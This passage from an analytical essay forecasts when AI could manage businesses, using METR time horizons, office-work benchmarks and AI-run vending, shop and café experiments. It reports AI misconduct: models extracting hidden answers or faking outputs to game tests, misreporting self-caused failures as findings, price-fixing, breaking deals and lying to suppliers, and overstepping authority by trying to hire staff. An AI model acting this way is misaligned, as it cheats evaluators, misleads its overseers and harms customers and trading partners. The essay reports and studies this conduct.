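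In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, METR sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

#### Human times

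METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and the rest are estimates. However, a consistent error in human times cannot change the doubling time. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is twice as long too, but horizons still grow at the same rate.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while treating the times people take on tasks as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at the fast pace. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, even though their failure suggests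 that the task is harder than the successful times imply. Including them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, or one and a half to two and a half months of progress.

An error in METR's task times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend, and the reanalysis could not rule one out. For instance, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. The horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, in March 2023, to 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview, which is 8.2 doublings at 136 days each. If METR's times are right for short tasks but twice as long as they should be for the longest ones, the horizon doubled only 7.2 times, and the doubling time is roughly 155 days. AI would then reach 80% success on tasks that take a work year about six months later, on top of the delay from the lower starting point.

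#### Newcomers and insiders

METR times people who have never seen the code before. It compares them to a new hire or a freelancer and says that somebody who does the same work every day would probably be faster. Wiblin thinks an insider might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. If so, a 12-hour horizon would be only 1.2 hours of an insider's work. Making up the difference would take 3.3 more doublings, which is 14 months at the fast pace and 23 at the slow one.

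Whether to apply this correction depends on whom the AI would replace. The correction applies when an owner compares an agent with a manager who has run the shop for ten years. It matters less for a new account or a first campaign, where a human would also start with little context, though an experienced campaign manager would still know things a newcomer doesn't.

#### The choice of tasks

When METR moved from its old task set to the January one, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers them an improvement, but it had no strict rule for selecting them, so another careful team could have found a different trend.

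Even on a fixed set of tasks, equal proportional increases in task length may not be equally hard for AIs to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. In the refit, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

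The fast trend since 2023 doesn't seem to be an illusion produced by models crossing the easy stretch, because the speed-up came after that stretch. The horizon doubled about every 174 days between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when models were mostly on the easy stretch, and about every 99 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of an hour, and Mythos Preview. Each figure comes from a single pair of noisy measurements.

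#### Cheating

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. According to Metavert, METR calculated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The lowest and highest are 4.6 doublings apart, or more than a year and a half of progress at the fast pace. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

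Less dramatic cheating affects other models too. According to Metavert, METR's Frontier Risk Report found that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR removes the cheating it finds, so it is hard to know how much remains in the published curves. If 16% of the successes in those curves were still due to cheating, an apparent success rate of 50% would really be 42%. Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon would then be about 12 hours instead of 17, a difference of about two and a half months of progress on the trend. Cheating matters more if it is increasing, because it would then account for part of the measured growth in task length.

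#### Tasks that a model never solves

A 50% success rate could mean that the AI has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the others. METR finds a mixture of the two. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

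This limits what an owner can gain by letting the AI try again. If the AI had an even chance on every task, it would solve 87.5% of them within three attempts. With METR's split, and an even chance on the inconsistent third, it would solve 62.5% within three attempts, and never more than two thirds however often it tried. A shop has the same kinds of task every month. If one of them is in the third that the AI never solves, the shop will need a rescue each time that task comes up, so the average success rate is a poor predictor of how many months the shop can go without one.

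### Could progress speed up?

METR's 2025 paper compared an exponential curve with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than the other two. Since then the estimated pace has increased, and there are two main arguments that it will increase again.

AI now speeds up AI research. The nonprofit METR reviewed confidential evidence from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main result, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR guessed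 that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public time horizons don't clearly show a doubled pace either. On the January task set, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, so twice that pace would be a doubling about every 45 days. The November figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The public trend and the doubled pace can both be right, because a trend line fitted over several years reacts slowly to a change in the last year, and Anthropic may not be typical. But anyone who uses 45 days in the formula now is relying on the confidential evidence.

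The feedback doesn't have to be strong to matter. If the first doubling takes 129 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings that could ever happen fit into

129 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,290 days,

or three and a half years, after which the formula gives an infinite horizon. No real quantity does that, but the formula is useful before it breaks down. Starting from Mythos Preview, it moves a work month at 80% success from April 2028 to November 2027, and a work year from July 2029 to June 2028.

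The other argument, from Cotra, is that very long projects may be bundles of shorter tasks. She points out that one person has to debug a failing test alone, while a team can divide up a month-long project and would always divide up a year-long one. If long projects do break down this way, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to handle a project of any size, with some of them managing the others. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly could itself take two months. Her argument is if anything more plausible for running a shop or a campaign than for software, since most of the work in a shop or campaign already comes in small pieces.

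This idea can be put mathematically. An AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If better models kept flattening that curve while doing equally well on short tasks, the task length at which it crosses 50% would grow towards infinity. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* finds this a useful way to understand why horizons could grow without limit within a finite time. He still recommends extending the horizon trend directly, because estimates of how steep the curve is are so noisy. METR's recent data give little sign of flattening. A flatter curve would raise the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, but that ratio was about six for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

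### Could progress slow down?

The first argument for a slowdown is that chip production may not keep up with demand. Wiblin reports that the world's supply of computing power for AI has been tripling every year, but that the number of machines able to print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. Companies can get around this for a while by designing better chips and outbidding other buyers. The strain on supply is already affecting prices. The cost of a given amount of computing power fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, but the rent for the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

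High rents also attract investment, and Wiblin puts the industry's total at around $600 billion this year. That money helps only if factories can make more chips. Meanwhile, when computing power is expensive, researchers can run fewer experiments and agents cost more to run on long tasks. Time horizons don't include that cost, so a model could reach a work-month horizon and still be too expensive for any shop to use.

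Part of the recent speed-up may also be a one-off. Since 2024, companies have put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever worked. They could multiply that computing power quickly while it was a small share of their total. Once it is a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total does, and the doubling time might lengthen again towards seven months. This argument is reasonable, but it has been hard to predict when the slowdown would come. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) observed in August 2025 that large increases in reinforcement learning had produced no very large jumps. He put that year's doubling time at about 135 days. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of 12 hours, more than three times GPT-5's on the same task set, and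 the November update shows no return to the slower pace.

According to METR, nobody can tell from the chart when a slowdown will come, because an exponential and the early part of an S-shaped curve look almost the same. Tiny differences in the data therefore lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Forecasters have to estimate the date from chips, money and research instead.

A slowdown in 2028 would come too late to affect the nearer dates much. If the horizon doubles every 129 days until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that, AI would reach a horizon of one work month at 80% success only two months later, in June 2028 instead of April. It would reach one work year 13 months later, in August 2030 instead of July 2029.

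## Adjusting a software trend for less structured work

All the dates in the previous section are for software. Running a shop, a social media account or a campaign involves messier tasks, with unclear goals, slow or ambiguous feedback and other people to deal with. To turn the software trend into a forecast for such work, a forecaster has to estimate how far AI's ability at it lags behind its ability at software, and whether that gap is growing.

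### Why coding may improve faster than management

AI companies train models to code with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program quickly tests each of the model's attempts, so nobody has to read the code. Wiblin says METR and many others have observed that the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest is how much such feedback a field provides.

Management provides much less. If a shop drops its cheapest products in March and has a bad summer, the owner may never learn whether the decision was wrong, because the weather or a new competitor could also be to blame. Comparing many shops helps, but luck makes even that slow. Suppose a better strategy raises yearly profit by 5%, and profits at similar shops have a standard deviation of 30% for other reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a company would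 need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 / 5)² ≈ 565

shops using the new strategy for a year, and as many using the old one. A programmer can often check a bug fix by running one test.

A company could get faster feedback by training the AI in a simulated shop, or by having another AI grade its plans. But the AI might learn to exploit the simulation or impress the grader. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test of freelance work in which a client wanted drawings and a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room. A grader that looked only at the picture would have rewarded this.

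Coding is also ahead because AI companies have worked hardest on it. Wiblin points out that programmers are expensive, so there is a large market for coding models, and that the companies badly want to automate their own research. Part of the gap could close quickly if they put the same effort into management, at least where someone can find a usable measure of success.

### Whether coding skills carry over

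Coding agents and managers both have to plan, keep track of what they have tried, look things up and notice their own mistakes. If training on code improves these general skills, AI could become good at management without much training in it.

The coding agents that impressed programmers in late 2025 offer some support for this view. Prominent sceptics had argued that AI could not do significant jobs until it could keep learning on the job, or until somebody made another major change to its design. As far as Wiblin can tell, nobody achieved either. Companies used more data and computing power, each step became less likely to fail, and eventually the agents could complete whole projects. This suggests that AI doesn't need a separate breakthrough to handle long projects. It is weaker evidence that skills transfer between fields, because these projects were mostly software.

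Nobody has published a good estimate of how much training on code carries over to less structured work. Wiblin says outsiders are "incredibly in the dark" about it, though the AI companies may know more from their own experiments. A direct test would be to take two copies of a model, train one much more on code, and have people grade both on management tasks without knowing which is which. Only a few companies have the models and computing power to do this at the scale that matters.

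Epoch AI has found a case where the transfer from software to less structured work seems to have failed. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had AI models do the group's own work, including a pilot experiment on other AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was able to run the experiment, but it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, without recognising that it had caused them.

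### Testing AI on other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the software measure to other fields. METR found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In early results, horizons for maths contests and science questions were close to the one for software, which was then about an hour and a half. The horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about a hundred times shorter. According to Epoch AI, the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark take people a median of about 112 seconds, and the best systems at the time solved a little over 40% of them.

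A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, or about 28 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 129 days. But computer tasks, maths problems and science questions all have results that people can check quickly, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether AI would improve at strategy or persuasion at the same rate.

Other benchmarks are closer to ordinary office work. OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, uses tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years' experience on average. The tasks are well specified, and the AI produces a finished piece of work. At first, experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Gizmodo reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons on a set of 220 tasks. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the graders preferred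 the human's work to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time.

By then, however, the graders were AIs. Wiblin thinks human graders might be less impressed, but he is confident that the models have improved a lot, because less than a year earlier the AI graders had preferred the human work. His inference is reasonable, but AI graders may still exaggerate the improvement.

Artificial Analysis, a company, tests AI on messier projects in its AA-Briefcase benchmark. According to *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), the benchmark has 91 tasks from four projects that would each take several weeks, in areas such as product management and corporate strategy. The AI has to find what it needs among material that includes more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. Graders check each piece of work against a list of requirements and compare its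 analysis and presentation with another model's.

The leading model in June 2026, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. Weaker models often missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones more often overlooked some of the requirements, including ones buried in the files. The better models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the instructions, and about 40% of those that needed information from five or more files. This weakness matters for running a business, because a shop manager also has to piece together information from suppliers, staff and old invoices.

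The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built the Remote Labor Index from paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 240 projects, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work and a median price of $200. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 met it on 15.8% in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November.

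Some of the rise to 15.8% came from a better set-up rather than better models. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it was good enough or the money ran out. An owner who uses an AI could do the same, so the improvement is still real.

Even a score of 100% on the index would not show that AI can manage a business. The index leaves out projects that require direct contact with clients and projects whose success takes a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Both features matter here, because a shop manager deals with customers all day and a political campaign can't be judged a success until the election.

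### Why the same model wins almost everything and finishes almost nothing

In mid-2026 Fable 5 was almost unbeatable on GDPval but completed only 3% of the tasks on AA-Briefcase. One reason is that GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's. A report with two mistakes can beat a professional's report with three, but it would fail AA-Briefcase's strictest measure. Professionals would probably miss some of AA-Briefcase's requirements too, so the 3% doesn't measure how far Fable 5 was from human performance.

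GDPval's instructions also state what the AI has to do, whereas in AA-Briefcase it has to discover some of the requirements. Remote Labor Index tasks are often difficult because of the kind of product they require. A model that writes excellent reports may be poor at animation or 3D design.

Requiring everything to be right also makes scores very low until a model is nearly perfect. On a revised version of AA-Briefcase, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 passed 66.1% of the individual checks. If a task had ten independent checks, a model with that pass rate would get all of them right

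0.661¹⁰ ≈ 0.016, or 1.6%

of the time. At 90% per check it would complete 35% of tasks, and at 95% it would complete 60%. Real checks are not independent, because a model that understands a project tends to pass many of them together, so the true completion rate is probably higher. But the pattern should hold. A benchmark that counts only finished work can stay close to zero for years while models improve, and then rise very fast.

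This may partly explain why the Remote Labor Index score jumped from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, released in September, to 41.3% for Fable 5.2 two months later. It also means that a 3% completion rate on these tasks is poor evidence that useful AI managers are far away.

Epoch's own tests have the opposite problem, because a high score can overstate how well a model did. Hong and colleagues found that the best models met 65% of the requirements for Epoch employees' tasks, but that Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes in every case. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work involving judgement. Epoch had also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. If testers keep removing tasks that AI has mastered, scores on the remaining tasks will understate its progress.

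Messy work also takes more than one skill. Claude Opus 5.5 scores about the same as Fable 5.2 on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, but it completes only 21.3% of the freelance projects, about half as many as Fable 5.2. A correction that is right for running a shop could easily be wrong for making videos or planning a campaign.

### Two corrections

The simplest correction assumes that AI is worse at management than at software but improves equally fast at both. If its horizon on management tasks is a tenth of its horizon on software tasks, it will reach a given horizon in management 3.3 doublings later than in software. At 129 days per doubling, that is about 14 months, the same delay as for the tenfold gap between newcomers and insiders. The delay is the same for a week of work as for a year.

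If management improves at half the rate, each doubling takes 258 days and the wait is twice as long. This changes forecasts of abilities that are nearly here only a little, but it delays distant ones by years. The table applies both corrections to Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on software, which was 3.1 hours in April 2026.

| Assumption about management tasks | Work month at 80% success | Work year at 80% success |
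|---|---|---|
| Same horizon and growth as software | April 2028 | July 2029 |
| A tenth of the horizon, same growth | June 2029 | September 2030 |
| Same horizon in April 2026, half the growth rate | April 2030 | November 2032 |
| A tenth of the horizon, half the growth rate | September 2032 | March 2035 |

Two people may therefore agree completely about software while one expects AI managers in 2028 and the other in 2035. Even the milder correction matters for a trial of AI-run shops that has to start by the end of 2027. The software trend puts the 80% horizon at about 93 hours by then, and a tenfold lag reduces it to about nine hours.

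Nobody has measured the lag for management, but the freelance projects allow a comparison, though a rough one because satisfying a client is a different standard from passing a program's tests. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks, slightly longer than the median freelance project, but it completed 4.2% of the freelance projects. Nine months later Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%, still less than half. So freelance work is at least nine months behind software, which is a little over two doublings of the horizon, or a factor of more than four. Management is probably further behind, since the freelance index excludes interaction with clients and slow results. A tenfold lag seems a reasonable starting guess.

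The freelance scores don't support the assumption of slower growth. If software's horizon rose from 12 hours to about 40 over those months, the logistic curve from the previous section implies that the success rate on 11.5-hour software tasks rose from about 50% to about 73%. Freelance scores rose from 4% to 41%, so the gap narrowed. Better set-ups may explain some of that, and companies may have trained their models on similar projects. The narrowing also doesn't show that strategy is catching up, because a client can judge a finished video in minutes, while a strategy takes longer to judge.

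### Data that would separate a constant lag from slower growth

A single measurement of the gap between the software and management horizons can't distinguish slower growth in management from a constant lag. Between the first version of GPT-4 and Mythos Preview, the software horizon doubled 8.2 times. If the management horizon had started at the same level and doubled half as often, it would now be 4.1 doublings behind, or a factor of 17. A constant 17-fold lag would produce the same gap today.

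If time horizons on management tasks grow as fast as those on software tasks, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. If they grow at half the rate, the gap becomes about 27-fold after one year and 71-fold after two. METR's horizon estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so one year of data might not be enough to tell these cases apart, but two years probably would be.

Researchers would need to test each new generation of models on the same software and management tasks, with the same tools and budgets, and have people grade the work by the same standard each time. They would also need a common unit for comparing progress on the two kinds of task. Wiblin doubts that saying a model has become 20% better at clean tasks and 10% better at messy ones means much. The time horizon was meant to provide such a unit, but it doesn't work on the Remote Labor Index, where the Center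 for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that took people longer. The models failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours.

If management turns out to be similar, "a tenth of the horizon" will have no clear meaning. Forecasters could still measure the lag in months by comparing the dates on which AI reaches the same success rate, relative to professionals, in software and in management. That requires a fair test of management, and the obvious tests are slow and expensive. Testing how well an AI runs something for a year takes a year, by which time the model is two or three doublings out of date. The existing AI-run shops and cafés are too few to provide a trend.

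Using AI graders would cut the cost, but they could produce a false trend. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, then had it grade projects by two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models roughly correctly, so it would be useful for choosing between them. But a judge that overrates the newest models makes AI appear to improve at messy work faster than it does, and the two corrections differ in that rate of improvement.

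If researchers began careful measurements now, they would probably need until the end of 2028 to tell whether the lag is constant or growing. Anyone forecasting what AI will be able to do by then has to give some probability to both possibilities.

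## Evidence from businesses run by AI

The corrections for management rest on a guess about how far AI's management skills lag behind its software skills. A more direct test is to give an AI a business and see whether it makes money. Researchers have been doing this since 2025, in simulations and with real shops. AI has become much better at the simulations, and it can run a small office vending business at a profit. None of the well-documented shops, cafés and online start-ups that it runs has made a profit yet.

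### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, which set up the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café, began with a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the current version, described in *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent gets $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders by email, moves goods from storage into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The location costs $2 a day, and an agent that misses the payment more than ten days in a row goes bankrupt. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count.

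Some of the difficulties come from Andon Labs' experience with real machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or offer one deal and deliver another. Deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers close, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and early models lost track of what they were doing. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, recounts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to contact the FBI after deciding that somebody had hacked its bank account.

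The best average score rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in roughly a year, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached $15,515. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers. They are also cheap to run compared with what they earn. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fees of $810 for a simulated year with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which earned $14,428.

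These scores are harder to compare with a person's. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could make about $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000, and Epoch AI concludes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled human could. But no human has earned that $63,000, and Andon Labs calculated it knowing how demand works in the simulation, which a newcomer would have to find out. The first version of Vending-Bench had a measured human baseline of $844. According to technews's summary of Andon Labs' account, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat it in May 2025. The two versions have different rules, so nobody knows whether an ordinary shopkeeper would beat Astra's $15,515.

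Recognising the test can also distort a model's score. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November. It suspected all year that it was in a test, and it recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it treated this as part of the test. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Two weeks later the same model made nearly all the sales in an experiment with real customers, so the ranking probably understates its ability. Remembering the paper might raise another model's score.

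### Ten months or six years

Imagine a forecaster who knows only that the best score went from $1,000 to $10,000 in a year and wants to know when it will reach $63,000. If the score grows tenfold every year, the wait is

12 × log₁₀(63,000 / 10,000) ≈ 9.6 months.

If it grows by $9,000 every year, the wait is

(63,000 − 10,000) / 9,000 ≈ 5.9 years.

Both curves go exactly through both points, so the data give no reason to prefer either. The forecaster has to choose a curve for some other reason, and that choice changes the forecast by five years.

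More data points do little to settle whether growth is exponential or linear, because the better fit depends on which model the forecast starts from. Claude Opus 4.7 had scored $10,937 by June 2026 at the latest. From there, tenfold yearly growth predicts about $19,000 by September, while Andon Labs' own linear trend, which rises by $822 a month, predicts about $13,400. Astra's score of $15,515 is closer to the linear prediction. If the forecast starts instead from Claude Opus 5, which scored $11,182 in late July, the exponential trend predicts about $16,400 two months later and the linear trend about $12,800, so Astra's score is closer to the exponential prediction.

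Andon Labs reports that its straight line has an R² of 0.95, meaning that it accounts for 95% of the variation in the record scores. A straight line would fit a perfectly exponential tenfold rise almost as well, with an R² of about 0.92, so the reported fit is not decisive. Starting from Astra's score, the straight line reaches $63,000 in July 2031 and the exponential reaches it in April 2027.

One vending machine has a limited number of customers, so its profits can't grow tenfold every year for long, and even the straight line should flatten as agents run out of mistakes to correct. That is a reason to doubt the exponential's date of April 2027. The line's date of 2031 could also be wrong, because a single improvement, such as learning which products sell best, could be worth thousands of dollars at once. A sensible forecast gives some probability to both curves. Better evidence will come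 soon, because by March 2027 the exponential would be at about $49,000 and the line at about $20,000.

### Cartels and broken promises

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed under pseudonyms in July 2026. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody should sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

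Andon Labs counted eleven agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to TechFeed. After abandoning one deal, Opus 5 did not tell Kimi K3 for a week. It also started wholesaling without being told to, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports similar behavior by an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, which planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

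This behaviour changes quickly from one version to the next, and not always for the better. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, but it still lied to suppliers. It once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its last distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs saw lying to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

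Astra never lied and has the highest score, so dishonesty isn't necessary for doing well. An owner would still have to worry about dishonesty, because price-fixing is a crime in the United States and a balance sheet doesn't show how the manager earned the money.

It is unclear whether the models would behave like this in a real shop. Five days before Andon Labs published the July results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Anthropic's standard audits may not create the temptations of a year-long price war. Petersson, one of Vending-Bench's designers, says nobody has established that models separate simulations from reality as reliably as people separate video games from life. This was a reply to people who are reassured by the idea that a model cheats only because it knows the game isn't real.

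### Harder simulations

In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, so an agent might talk them into deals that no real supplier would accept. *E-Commerce Bench* avoids this by using fixed rules to determine what suppliers accept and a language model only to word their replies. The agent runs several online stores for a simulated year, with product data from a real platform and a calendar of promotions, natural disasters and supply failures. GPT-5.6 Sol turned starting funds of 100,000 into 1,431,425, the most of 18 models, but ranked 16th on avoiding fraud. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview ended with 416,252 and was the best at learning during the year, getting lower prices from suppliers as it reordered.

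In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the agent has the larger job of running a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research, negotiates with large clients and posts on social media. It can't see how satisfied its customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales data and complaints. Competitors keep improving, and the results of a decision may take weeks to appear. The feedback is much closer to the slow, ambiguous kind that makes management hard to train for.

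Only three of 16 models finished above $1 million in the best of their three runs. Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. A simple program with fixed prices and a few rules for adjusting capacity made $15.8 million without using a language model. The comparison slightly favors the program, because Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the same simulation, which a real founder couldn't do. But it shows that a simple, steady strategy was available and that no model found one as good.

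The other runs matter more to anyone thinking of hiring an AI. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other attempts, and Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of its three. An AI that makes a large profit in one run out of three and goes bankrupt in the other two would not meet a criterion based on success rates. Chen and colleagues also tried a 50-day version, and no model finished it with more money than it started with. They take this as a sign that the models are weak at short-term goals too, although 50 days may be too short for most new companies to earn back what they spend on finding customers.

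### Anthropic's office shop

In the first well-documented real-world test, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

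Claudius lost money. Its largest single loss came from tungsten cubes, which it bought in quantity because staff found them funny, and which it then sold below cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. It agreed to stop when somebody pointed this out, but started again within days. For about a day it claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

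A second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that by December 2025 Claudius rarely had a loss-making week and also had shops in New York and London. Much of the improvement came from routine procedures, which Anthropic described as bureaucracy. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

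Giving Claudius an AI boss, "Seymour Cash", was less useful. Seymour Cash cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. This is a problem for Cotra's argument that agents could handle long projects by managing each other.

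The shop still needed rescues, by the definitions used for the forecasts above. An employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone. It also announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, and the project's staff had to take the job back from him. Claudius could not pay for anything without human involvement.

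The shop also made its profit under favourable conditions. It was inside an office, its customers were captive and unusually curious, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it paid commercial rent. It was also one of several small ventures. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related companies, with total sales of just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine.

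Even so, these machines are one of the few ways to measure how far AI's performance in real businesses lags behind its performance in simulations. AI first beat the human baseline in the original Vending-Bench in May 2025, and Andon Labs says the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit by the end of that year. That is a lag of about seven months for the simplest kind of shop.

### A shop and a café

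In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with staff and rent. An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. *World's first AI store manager* gives its budget as $100,000. About $94,000 was left when the shop opened, and about $64,000 three months later. At that rate, about $10,000 a month, the money would run out in early 2027.

An agent called Mona runs the café in Stockholm. PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) after the café's first two weeks, but after two months the café was nearly out of money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported on 12 November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Curiosity probably caused the early boom.

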